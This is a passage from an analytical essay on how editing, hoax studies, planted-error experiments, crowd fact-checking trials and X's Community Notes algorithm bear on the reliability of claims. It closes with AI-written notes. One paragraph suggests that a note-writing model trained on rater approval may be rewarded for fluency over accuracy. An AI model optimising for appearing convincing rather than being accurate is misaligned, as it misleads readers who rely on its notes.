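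### Who the editors are

The number of editors matters less if they all think alike, since they will tend to miss the same errors. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using about 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the person had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They used the variance of these scores to measure how politically mixed an article's editors were. The estimates were rough, with a correlation of 0.35 with the party that editors said they supported, among 28 American editors who answered a survey.

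Articles with a more mixed group of editors had higher predicted grades. A one-unit increase in the variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other two groups. But one unit is the full range of this scale, and the variance across all the editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the raw variance, an increase of 0.04 would multiply the odds for political articles by about 1.12.

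When Shi and colleagues held length and the number of edits constant in the same regression, articles with more editors had lower grades. This doesn't mean that an extra editor does harm. Suppose two articles have the same length and 200 edits each, but one has 20 editors and the other has 150. At least 100 of the second article's editors made only one edit, so fewer of them are likely to have worked on it in depth. Holding length constant also removes most of the credit that editors would get for adding text.

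Mixed groups argued at greater length on talk pages, with less hostility, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research by Kittur and Kraut (2008) that also linked longer talk pages to better articles. One editor in the survey recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality, but thought it had improved the article. People chose which articles to work on, though, so the editors who put up with opponents may simply have been better editors. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that groups assembled at random might not show the same benefit.

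Political slant is closer to accuracy than a grade is. According to Shi and colleagues, Greenstein and Zhu found that more interaction among editors reduced individual biases and made Wikipedia's coverage of US politics more neutral. Shi and colleagues say they replicated this, because the average political score of an article's editors approached zero as their number grew. But that score describes the editors, not the text. Averages of larger groups vary less anyway, and the scoring treated people who had added little political text as neutral. Many people fixing typos would therefore bring the average close to zero without changing the article's slant.

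Similar but qualitative evidence comes from outside the English edition. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, describes ideological disagreement among the Serbian edition's contributors as a strength.

### What an article-quality score measures

Volunteers can't keep quality grades up to date for every article, so researchers have built models to predict them. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (Das, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works in over 300 languages. Wikimedia reports in a progress note that a language-agnostic model of article quality is in operation.

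The model uses six features of the page. It compares each one with a high standard for that language edition, usually the level that only the top 5 percent of articles reach, and gives full marks for meeting the standard or a proportion for falling short. The score is a weighted sum of these marks, from 0 to 1. Length counts as the square root of the number of characters, and the model measures references, headings and links relative to it. Here is how a stub like the hamlet's might score, using the lowest standards that Das and colleagues allow:

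| Feature | Weight | Example stub | Share of full marks | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.395 | 400 characters | 0.20 | 0.079 |
| References | 0.181 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.060 |
| Section headings | 0.123 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Links to other articles | 0.115 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.115 |
| Images and other media | 0.114 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Categories | 0.070 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.014 |

The total is about 0.27. Adding two photographs of the hamlet would raise it to about 0.38, but changing the population from 27 to 72 would not affect it. The model counts references but does not assess their content, so a link to the census table adds no more to the total than a link to a website that copied the article.

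Das and colleagues tested the model against editors' grades rather than factual accuracy. On 12,640 English articles, it predicted the exact grade 41 percent of the time and came within one grade 82 percent of the time. An older Wikimedia model, which can use features specific to English, predicted the exact grade 59 percent of the time. Das and colleagues leave the relationship between an article's quality and its reliability to future research.

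Some models give odd results when there is little text to judge. Wikimedia's *Wikipedia article quality classification*, the documentation for an older model, shows sample output for a meaningless page of two short sentences. The model's most likely rating for the page is stub, at 27 percent, but it also gives a 17 percent probability that the page is a featured article.

The six-feature model does not use edit history, so its score contains no direct information about scrutiny. Other models do use edit history. *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023), a literature review, lists an article's age and number of contributions among the features researchers have used, and Bassani and Viviani included changes by occasional users among their 264 features. Such features may improve the predictions, but they would make the scores unsuitable for testing whether more editors improve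 an article, because the scores would already depend partly on editing activity. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model trained only on the articles' content.

### Contradictions between articles

Researchers can look for errors directly by finding articles that contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages that conflict with a given statement. The system checked 700 facts from randomly chosen parts of the English edition and flagged 44. People confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3 percent of the 700, contradicted something elsewhere on the site (99 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 5.0 percent). Semnani and colleagues call this a lower bound because the system may have missed some contradictions.

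The estimate is a lower bound on contradictions, not errors. When two statements conflict, at least one is wrong, but the one in the sample may be right. The method also misses any error that no other article contradicts. It would almost certainly miss a wrong population figure for the hamlet, or a hoax about an invented village. It works worst on isolated pages, which often have the fewest editors. Even if a breakdown by grade showed fewer contradictions in stubs, that might only mean that other articles rarely mention their subjects.

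Prominent articles contain contradictions too. Semnani and colleagues built a larger collection of contradictions from Wikipedia's "vital articles", a list of 50,000 that volunteers have prioritised for improvement. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, while Costa's own article gave a birth date that made him 34. Of the 331 contradictions, 55 percent were numerical, and in many of those the numbers differed by only one, which a reader is unlikely to notice from a single page.

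The collection can't show whether vital articles are more accurate than others. Its 331 contradictions are about 0.4 percent of an initial pool of 89,300 facts, but a quick automatic filter discarded most of that pool before people examined the rest. The random sample went through a different process, so its 3.3 percent isn't comparable with the 0.4 percent.

The breakdown by subject is also less useful than it looks. Semnani and colleagues report inconsistency rates of 17.7 percent for history and 5.6 percent for mathematics, with three other subjects between them. All five figures are above the overall rate of 3.3 percent, so they may be each subject's share of the flagged facts rather than the proportion of its facts that are inconsistent. In that case, history could have the highest figure because Wikipedia has a lot of history content.

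The closest thing to a test of the grades is still the medical students' check, but the students rated the quality of whole articles. A more useful test would compare randomly chosen facts from articles of each grade with outside sources. Until someone does that, a system that uses grades to measure accuracy relies on an assumption that is probably unfair to correct stubs.

### Editions with hardly any reviewers

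A page in a small language edition may never have had a competent reviewer, because the edition has almost none. When Kenneth Wehr began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he deleted almost everything in it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Wikimedia's language committee later agreed to close the edition, for reasons given in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Although the language has about 60,000 speakers, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translators and AI tools had frequently produced nonsense.

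An English stub and a Greenlandic one may both have a single editor, yet their claims should be discounted very differently. Anyone who opened the English stub about the hamlet would at least notice if the sentences made no sense. A visitor to the Greenlandic edition who didn't know the language wouldn't, so the detection chance in the survival formula would be close to zero. The prior error rate would also be much higher if the author couldn't read the article either.

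Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40 and 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in the edition for Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, had portions made this way. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), an audit of the encyclopedia as training data for language models, notes that machine translation can leave whole sections mistranslated or untranslated.

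*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) gives a more systematic count, covering 889 articles in many languages. It flagged articles that were created by a bot or with Wikipedia's translation tool, and articles whose recent editors were mostly bots. It flagged 13 percent of the articles overall and 42 percent of those in Swahili, but no more than 7 percent in most European editions. These figures don't measure errors, because a person may have carefully corrected a translation before publishing it. The method also identified bots only by their usernames.

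Bots can also distort contributor counts. Das and colleagues found that bots made as many as 92 percent of the revisions to the Vietnamese Wikipedia in 2014.

Translation also makes Wikipedia's language editions less independent of one another. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes a contributor to the Italian edition who translated dozens of articles from French, a common practice. A date that appears in both editions may therefore have only one source. The paper warns that AI-generated text can spread between languages in the same way.

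A larger community can fall behind on reviewing too. Contributors to the Korean Wikipedia have long tracked translations that nobody has reviewed, and they once organised events to repair bad ones. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes what happened after some of them began drafting translations with an AI tool called WikiVault. They produced more translations without gaining more capacity to review them, and one participant reported that 3,366 articles were still in the category for unreviewed translations. That category is public, and an AI system that checked it would learn more about how well one of those pages had been reviewed than it could from the number of editors.

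## Hoaxes and planted errors: how long false claims survive

To measure how long false claims stay on Wikipedia, which quality grades can't show, some researchers study hoaxes. Wikipedia's logs show when each hoax appeared and when editors deleted it, whereas nobody knows when most errors began. Other researchers put false claims into articles themselves and time the corrections.

### How quickly editors catch hoaxes

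In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied Wikipedia hoax articles, which describe things that don't exist, such as "Balboa Creole French", the supposed language of an island in California. They left out false statements in otherwise genuine articles because Wikipedia has no tag for a single false fact.

"Disinformation on the Web", a 2016 study of Wikipedia hoaxes, counted an article as a hoax if a patroller had reviewed it, an editor had flagged it as a possible hoax, and editors had then discussed and deleted it. In the English Wikipedia, 21,218 articles met this definition. The label depends on the editors' verdict, so an article about a real but very obscure subject would also count as a hoax if they deleted it by mistake.

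Most hoaxes didn't last long. Patrollers reached 80 percent of new articles within an hour of creation, and editors flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol. Detection then slowed sharply, reaching 92 percent after a day, 94 percent after a week and 96 percent after a month. About 1 percent of the hoaxes lasted more than a year.

A hoax that survived its first day had a 90 percent chance of lasting another day, a 50 percent chance of lasting another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting another year, and these chances kept rising as the hoax aged. Patrol volunteers also reviewed 2,692 hoaxes without catching them.

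### Hard to notice, or hardly looked at

The chances could rise because editors remove the obvious hoaxes first. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hoaxes are obvious, each with a 99 percent chance of being caught on any day, and 100 are subtle, each with a 1 percent chance. About 11 percent of the hoaxes survive the first day, and 91 percent of those survive the second. The survival rate rises because nearly all the remaining hoaxes are subtle, even though no individual hoax has become harder to catch. The survival formula produces the same pattern when some errors are harder to detect than others.

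But the same curve would appear if all hoaxes were equally detectable and people stopped looking for them. A volunteer patroller visits each new article and is supposed to doubt it, but most later visitors just want to read it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that survival times can't separate the two explanations. A hoax may last because its author was skilful, or because the patroller was careless and few people saw it afterwards.

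Obscurity can't fully explain how long hoaxes survive. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the typical one had 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). 375 hoaxes had more than 1,000 views, and 24 had more than 10,000. If each view had carried even a 5 percent chance of detection, practically none would have reached 1,000. Most readers evidently didn't notice anything wrong, or noticed and did nothing.

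### What separates hoaxes from genuine articles

Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, with three other groups of articles created on the same days. These included failed hoaxes, which editors caught during patrol, and wrongly flagged articles, which were genuine ones that editors had suspected and then cleared.

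| Feature | Genuine, never flagged | Genuine, wrongly flagged | Successful hoax | Failed hoax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median length in words | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text, without links or other markup | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Median number of links to other articles | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Creator had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

The wrongly flagged articles had less Wikipedia formatting than the successful hoaxes. Editors seem to have relied heavily on formatting, which a patient hoaxer can copy and an inexperienced but honest author may not know how to use.

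Other signs are harder to fake. About 60 percent of the genuine articles covered a subject that other Wikipedia articles had already mentioned, compared with 40 percent of the successful hoaxes and 20 percent of the failed ones. The articles that a genuine page linked to were also more likely to link to one another.

Some hoaxers apparently mentioned their subject on another page before creating the hoax. For 24 percent of the successful hoaxes, the first mention on another page appeared less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5 percent for genuine articles. Anonymous users had added 45 percent of these first mentions, compared with 19 percent for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers, in which case their mentions did not corroborate the hoaxes.

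They trained a classifier on these features, and it told successful hoaxes from genuine articles with 92 percent accuracy. But half of the test articles were hoaxes, and hoaxes are rare on Wikipedia. If one article in 1,000 were a hoax and the classifier correctly identified 92 percent of both hoaxes and genuine articles, only about 1 percent of the articles it flagged would be hoaxes. The classifier could still give volunteers a useful list of pages to check, but a chatbot shouldn't reject an article because the classifier flagged it.

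People did worse than the classifier. Kumar and colleagues paired 64 successful hoaxes with genuine articles that looked similar and asked online workers to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web. The workers were right 66 percent of the time and the classifier 86 percent, but the classifier could also use the creator's history and the links between other articles. When it had only the features visible on the page, its accuracy fell to 47 percent, about the same as guessing, because the pairing had made those features nearly useless. A chatbot that receives only a page's text is in much the same position as the workers.

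The workers also tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoaxes were usually longer. One of the genuine articles they misjudged most often was a very short, clumsily worded entry on DXMM, a Philippine radio station, for which only 31 percent of judgements were correct. People who distrust short, plain pages would probably distrust the hamlet's article too.

### What edit histories add

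*HOAXPEDIA* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) tested whether hoaxes can be identified from their text alone, using 311 known hoaxes and about 30,000 genuine articles with similar titles. The two groups read almost identically, with typical sentences of 21 or 22 words and the same reading difficulty. During one deletion debate, an editor wrote, "I wouldn't have questioned it had I come across it organically".

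Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke scored hoax classifiers by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the hoaxes and raises few false alarms. With two genuine articles for every hoax, the best text classifier scored 0.84, while a simpler classifier scored 0.88 using only the months in which people had edited each article. With 100 genuine articles per hoax, the scores were 0.79 and 0.80. They conclude that edit histories identify hoaxes better than text does, but they could recover histories for only 164 of the hoaxes, so the two classifiers weren't tested on the same set.

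A more serious problem is that the histories include the hoax's discovery. Editing peaked in the last quarter of the history for 75 percent of hoaxes and 42 percent of genuine articles, and Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute the late peaks in hoaxes to the deletion debates. A hoax that nobody has noticed has had no such debate. The remaining clue would be that hoaxes rarely had editing peaks in the second or third quarter (2 and 4 percent, against 17 and 22 percent for genuine articles), but the hamlet's article was also quiet in the middle of its history. The genuine articles had similar titles to the hoaxes but were not chosen to be equally obscure, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise neglected articles.

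### Jar'Edo Wens

In May 2005 an anonymous editor in Australia added a god called Jar'Edo Wens to Wikipedia's article on Aboriginal mythology, then created a separate page for him. The name was probably a disguised "Jared Owens". According to The Journal's *Wikipedia's longest-lived hoax has finally been outed*, the same editor also added a god called Yohrmum ("your mum"). Someone removed Yohrmum within two years as suspected old vandalism, but left Jar'Edo Wens in place.

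A 2015 Washington Post story carried by IOL describes the page's edit log. Someone fixed the grammar in 2006, and in 2009 someone added a notice that the page lacked sources. In November 2014 an anonymous user tagged it as a possible hoax after failing to find the god in several reliable sources on Aboriginal religion. An administrator deleted the page on 3 March 2015, when it had been up for more than nine years and nine months. By then a book on atheism had included the god in a chapter about gods who had fallen out of favour.

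The grammar fix and the notice about sources would each have raised a count of contributors, but neither editor seems to have checked whether the god existed. The grammar fix may have made the page more convincing. The notice was more useful because readers could see from it that sources were missing, but nobody acted on it for five years. The anonymous user in 2014 did the first real check in the log. The failed search was good evidence because books on Aboriginal religion could be expected to mention a god of earthly knowledge.

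### The hoaxes missing from every collection

Kumar and colleagues could study only hoaxes that somebody had found. About 212 of these, or 1 percent, lasted more than a year. If another 1,000 had been on the site for over a year without anyone noticing, the share would be 5.5 percent, and with another 10,000 it would be 33 percent. The deletion records are compatible with any of these shares.

Wikipedia certainly contained undiscovered hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues' classifier flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, and an editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it after 6 years and 11 months. The Washington Post story reported that editors had discovered 15 of Wikipedia's 16 most egregious hoaxes in the previous six months, so anyone studying the worst hoaxes half a year earlier would have missed nearly all of them.

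Lists of the longest-lived hoaxes have a related bias toward older hoaxes. All five that The Journal listed in 2015 dated from 2005, before Wikipedia introduced patrol in November 2007. A hoax from 2008 could not have lasted nine years by 2015, so the list doesn't show that patrol solved the problem.

### Planting errors and timing their removal

Planting errors lets a researcher count the ones nobody finds. In August 2004 Alexander Halavais, then an assistant professor at the University at Buffalo, put 13 errors into Wikipedia. He wrote, for example, that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. According to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), he expected the obscure errors to last for some time. Editors removed all 13 within three hours.

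According to a history of Wikipedia on English Gratis, critics pointed out that once an editor had caught one error, the account's list of contributions led to the rest. Thirteen removals that follow from one discovery are closer to one observation than to thirteen, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

Magnus, the philosopher who doubted that readers could judge Wikipedia's claims, tried to avoid this in late 2007 by making his "fibs" harder to trace to one another. He put them mostly into articles about philosophers. *Fibs in Wikipedia*, his published raw data, lists 36 fibs. Within 48 hours, editors removed 15, marked 3 as needing a citation, and left the other 18 alone. The removals still weren't independent, because three people made at least nine of them.

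In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, Anderson (2008) reported a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, excluding the fibs that nobody fixed. Half of the 36 fibs had received no response after nearly two days, so the median for all of them is at least that long.

Some of the surviving fibs were conspicuous. Editors removed a story about Hegel running naked through a foyer while chanting the Lord's Prayer, but left claims that McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose and that Nietzsche had considered burning his unsold books for the insurance money. A careful reader would probably have been suspicious of both, so inattention seems to explain their survival better than the difficulty of spotting them. An editor questioned a fib about Hume's wrestling after 52 hours, but only because an unrelated vandal had just damaged the same article.

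Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although the site and its community had changed.

Gregory Kohs, a former Wikipedia editor and a critic of the site, put outlandish errors into 31 articles. More than two months later, editors had still not found half of them, according to the Washington Post. Kohs estimated that over 100,000 people had seen one of the surviving errors, in the article on inflammation. Editors did correct an error about an obscure canal in New York, but not ones about Ecuadorian customs or Japanese history. Kohs's choice of errors may have affected the total, but the contrast suggests that whether an error is caught can depend more on who the editors are than on how prominent the subject is.

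If real errors were as easy to find as planted ones, a detection rate of one half would mean one undiscovered error for every discovered one. Real errors are probably harder to find, because these researchers mostly planted statements without references. An op-ed in The Signpost (2013) argued that editors often remove or tag unreferenced claims quickly but rarely notice a false claim with a plausible reference, particularly if the reference is offline and they don't know the subject.

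### Ethical objections and an alternative

These experiments deceive readers who haven't agreed to take part, and they take up volunteers' time. Editors told Halavais to stop "falsifying information". The Morning News' *Here There Be Monsters* says that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales was very annoyed when a teacher named Kelly had students plant a hoax as coursework. Defenders can reply that a short-lived false claim about a philosopher's hobbies does little harm and reveals a weakness that affects every reader, but that defence doesn't cover Kohs's error, which stayed in a medical article for weeks.

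The objections also limit what such experiments can find out. A well-referenced false drug dose would be a much better test than a fib about Hume, but planting one would be indefensible. Anderson notes that in larger experiments, editors would be more likely to connect the errors and would respond faster and more harshly.

Researchers can use retracted papers to time corrections without planting errors. They matched Wikipedia's revision histories against records of retracted papers and identified 1,181 citations, whether or not an editor had noticed the problem. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports a median correction time of nearly four years. Corrections were fastest in physical science, at 228 days. A sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true, so these figures are a better measure of slow maintenance than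 of falsehood. In about half of the cases, the editor had added the citation before the retraction, so the article went out of date without anyone editing it, and nothing on the page would have alerted a reader.

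## Crowd-checking trials: how many reviewers a claim needs

In a crowd-checking trial, researchers choose how many people judge each claim, then compare the group's verdict with that of professionals. Hoaxes and planted errors on Wikipedia show how much its volunteers miss, but not how many people it would take to catch those errors, because nobody controls how many people look at a page.

### Laypeople and fact-checkers

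Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as worth checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article separately. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each. Half of these raters could also see the publisher's web domain.

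The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict on only 49 percent of the articles, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Allen and colleagues used that correlation as the standard for politically balanced groups of laypeople. When raters could see the publisher, groups of 8 had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, which was not significantly below the standard. When raters could not see the publisher, groups needed 12 people to get a result that was not significantly below it. Groups of 22 reached 0.66, and groups larger than about 26 did little better.

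This comparison favours the laypeople because it measured them against the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against only one other. An average contains less random error, so it is easier to match. If the three fact-checkers' scores were equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average is equivalent to about 0.57 with any one of them, which is below the fact-checkers' 0.62. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism. It reports that fifty laypeople did slightly worse than one fact-checker on a like-for-like comparison, though that is still a good result for people who had read a few lines.

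### Why crowds did worse on fresh news

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They chose 135 popular stories from low-quality outlets and had professionals and about 90 ordinary Americans evaluate each one within 72 hours of publication. The professionals' most common verdict counted as the right answer. Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report in *A Modest Ox* that a single professional agreed with the others' most common verdict 72.8 percent of the time, while groups of laypeople stayed below 63 percent, though groups with high political knowledge reached 64 percent. The best machine-learning methods for combining the laypeople's answers reached 68 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for a professional on the same articles.

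Some of the gap may be due to chance, since each percentage is based on 135 articles and has a margin of error of about 8 points. Sanderson and Tucker also point to three differences in design: which articles the raters saw, how soon they saw them, and whether they read them in full.

Resnick and colleagues reused articles from both trials, which makes the choice of articles a less likely explanation. On 98 of the low-quality stories from the Godel trial, panels of 19 or more laypeople outperformed three journalists. Reading the whole article probably isn't the explanation either, because Godel's raters had more information than Allen's, and Resnick's raters did well with full articles.

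Timing is the best remaining explanation. Resnick's raters saw the stories weeks or months after publication, when other outlets could already have confirmed or debunked them. The trial doesn't prove this, because its raters had also passed a short test of political knowledge, and some of them had to look for evidence. But if timing is the explanation, a crowd's success depends partly on whether somebody else has already checked the claim. Somebody usually checks a news story within weeks, but the hamlet's population may never be checked.

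### The depth of a check

Resnick and colleagues also varied what the raters did. One group just read the article. Another had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third reviewed up to four links that the searchers had submitted. Each article received 54 ratings per group, and four journalists, who also searched for evidence, rated the same articles. The researchers then asked how many laypeople it took to predict a further journalist's rating as well as a panel of one, two or three journalists did. (A figure such as 7.7 means using eight raters for some articles and seven for the rest.)

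| What the laypeople did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the article | 7.7 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Read it and searched for evidence | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Read it and reviewed other people's links | 3.8 | 13.6 | more than 54 |

A count of checkers therefore means little unless we know what they did. The depth of a check depends on how many people made it, how independent and competent they were, and whether they looked at the evidence. In this trial, adding people only partly made up for not searching. Eight readers did about as well as four searchers, but 54 readers did worse than eight searchers.

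Resnick and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each judgement is the sum of the truth, an error shared by the whole group, and the individual's own random error. Averaging more judgements removes the random errors but leaves the shared one. In the search condition, the average ratings of two separate groups of 18 laypeople correlated at 0.94 with each other, but the average of 18 laypeople correlated at only 0.74 with a journalist's rating.

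The shared links illustrate why independence matters. A single rater did slightly better with links other people had found than with their own search. But when the researchers averaged five or more raters, those who had searched for themselves did better, probably because raters who had all read the same few links made the same mistakes.

Choosing more competent raters mostly reduced the number needed. In Allen's trial, using only raters with high political knowledge, or only those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. In groups of 26, selecting raters this way made no significant difference. These general abilities aren't the same as expertise in a subject. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites earlier research in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than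 to those of scientists.

The advantage from searching may be somewhat overstated. More people dropped out or failed the test when the task included a search, so those who remained may have been more diligent. All these results also depend on taking journalists' opinions as the right answer. Liberal raters agreed with the journalists more than conservative raters did, and Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether that reflected knowledge or a shared political bias.

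### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes applies crowd-checking to live posts on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). If X simply averaged the ratings, a large political faction could promote any note it liked. Instead, it uses an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula for the rating that the algorithm predicts from rater u on note n:

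predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of ratings to be favourable, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The last term is the viewpoint match. The rater and the note each have a position on a single scale, and the product of the two positions is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers these positions entirely from the ratings, but according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), the raters' positions align closely with left and right in politics.

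The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, subject to a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. Because the penalty on general helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint whenever viewpoint can explain it. X displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it Not Helpful if iₙ is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes that score in between have the status Needs More Ratings.

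As a simplified example, suppose that μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and their positions are fixed at +1 or −1. A Helpful rating is then 0.6 above what the algorithm would predict without the note's two terms, so those terms have to account for the difference.

| Note | Ratings | Note's position (fₙ) | General helpfulness (iₙ) | Displayed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 Helpful, five from each side | 0 | 0.59 | Yes |
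| B | 40 Helpful, all from the +1 side | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |
| C | 40 Helpful from the +1 side, 10 Not Helpful from the −1 side | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |

Viewpoint can't explain why both sides liked note A, because moving the note towards one side would lower the predicted ratings from the other. General helpfulness must therefore account for almost all of the 0.6. With note B, either term could explain the ratings, and the combination with the smallest penalty assigns five-sixths of the difference to viewpoint. Note C gets the same score as note B, even though 80 percent of its raters found it helpful.

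Nobody has objected to note B, but the algorithm has no evidence about what the other side thinks, so it leaves the note at Needs More Ratings instead of labelling it Not Helpful. Few live systems distinguish a little-checked claim from a bad one, although someone reading the post sees no note in either case.

The formula tests for one kind of independence. It protects against errors that one political side would make and the other would notice, as politically mixed groups of editors may do on Wikipedia. Errors that both sides miss, such as a wrong population for the hamlet, can still pass.

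### Accuracy, delay and the notes nobody sees

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the Community Notes programme, cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test to health notes. They used language models to judge whether a note's cited evidence was relevant, whether the note represented it correctly, and whether the note was helpful. Only 73 percent of the notes that the crowd had rated Helpful passed. They conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. The two figures are compatible, because a note can be true and still cite a page that doesn't support it, and the language models may have made mistakes. But a rater who opened the links should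 have caught many of these failures.

Chuai and colleagues found that X had shown the public only 10.0 percent of 437,396 notes from up to July 2024, and that 30.2 percent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. Once a note was visible, raters with views similar to its author's became more supportive and those with opposing views more hostile. Some of the hostile rating may be organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel whose subscribers, over 160,000 of them, were asked to rate down a note correcting one of the channel owner's posts. The note lost its Helpful status after about a day.

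Notes often lack a verdict because too few people have rated them. A note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X displays it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54 percent of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. The shortage is worst in small languages. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none rated Helpful.

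Verdicts also take time. For health posts up to August 2025, Wu and colleagues found a median of 10.4 hours between a post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours from note to verdict. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all subjects from September 2025 to March 2026, reports a median of about 6 hours from note to verdict. These medians leave out notes that never got a verdict, which made up 87.9 percent of the notes in Wu's data.

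X displays so few notes that the absence of one is only weak evidence that a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Of the posts Grok judged false, 25.4 percent had a note flagging them, and X displayed one in 27.5 percent of those cases, so about 7 percent carried a visible warning. For posts Grok judged true, the figure was about 1.6 percent. If Grok's verdicts were right and half of the posts were false, a post without a visible warning would still have a 48.6 percent chance of being false. A model that treated the missing note as confirmation would make almost the same mistake as one that trusted the hamlet's article because nobody had corrected it.

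### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems write notes since September 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, a single system, Miller and colleagues' Community Writer, wrote 52 percent of visible notes.

R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI-written notes and 8.9 percent of human ones, partly because X offers AI systems posts that users have already flagged and that tend to be widely seen. When Li and Bakker compared their own AI writer with people on the same posts, X displayed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings instead of 51, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Among people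 who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The display rate is therefore a poor measure of a note's quality, because it depends heavily on how many people rate the note.

The AI notes may well be better written and better sourced, as raters in Li and Bakker's trial thought. But one of the models in the Community Writer was further trained on what raters had found helpful. If raters mistake fluency for accuracy, that training could reward the model for fluency rather than accuracy. And when one system writes half of the visible notes, its errors are likely to recur across them. Human notes aren't fully independent either, since many rely on the same professional fact-checkers, as *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out. Even if ten notes repeating one fact-check each get hundreds of approving ratings, only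 one person may have opened the evidence.

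## Laboratory tests: how models weigh sources placed in front of them

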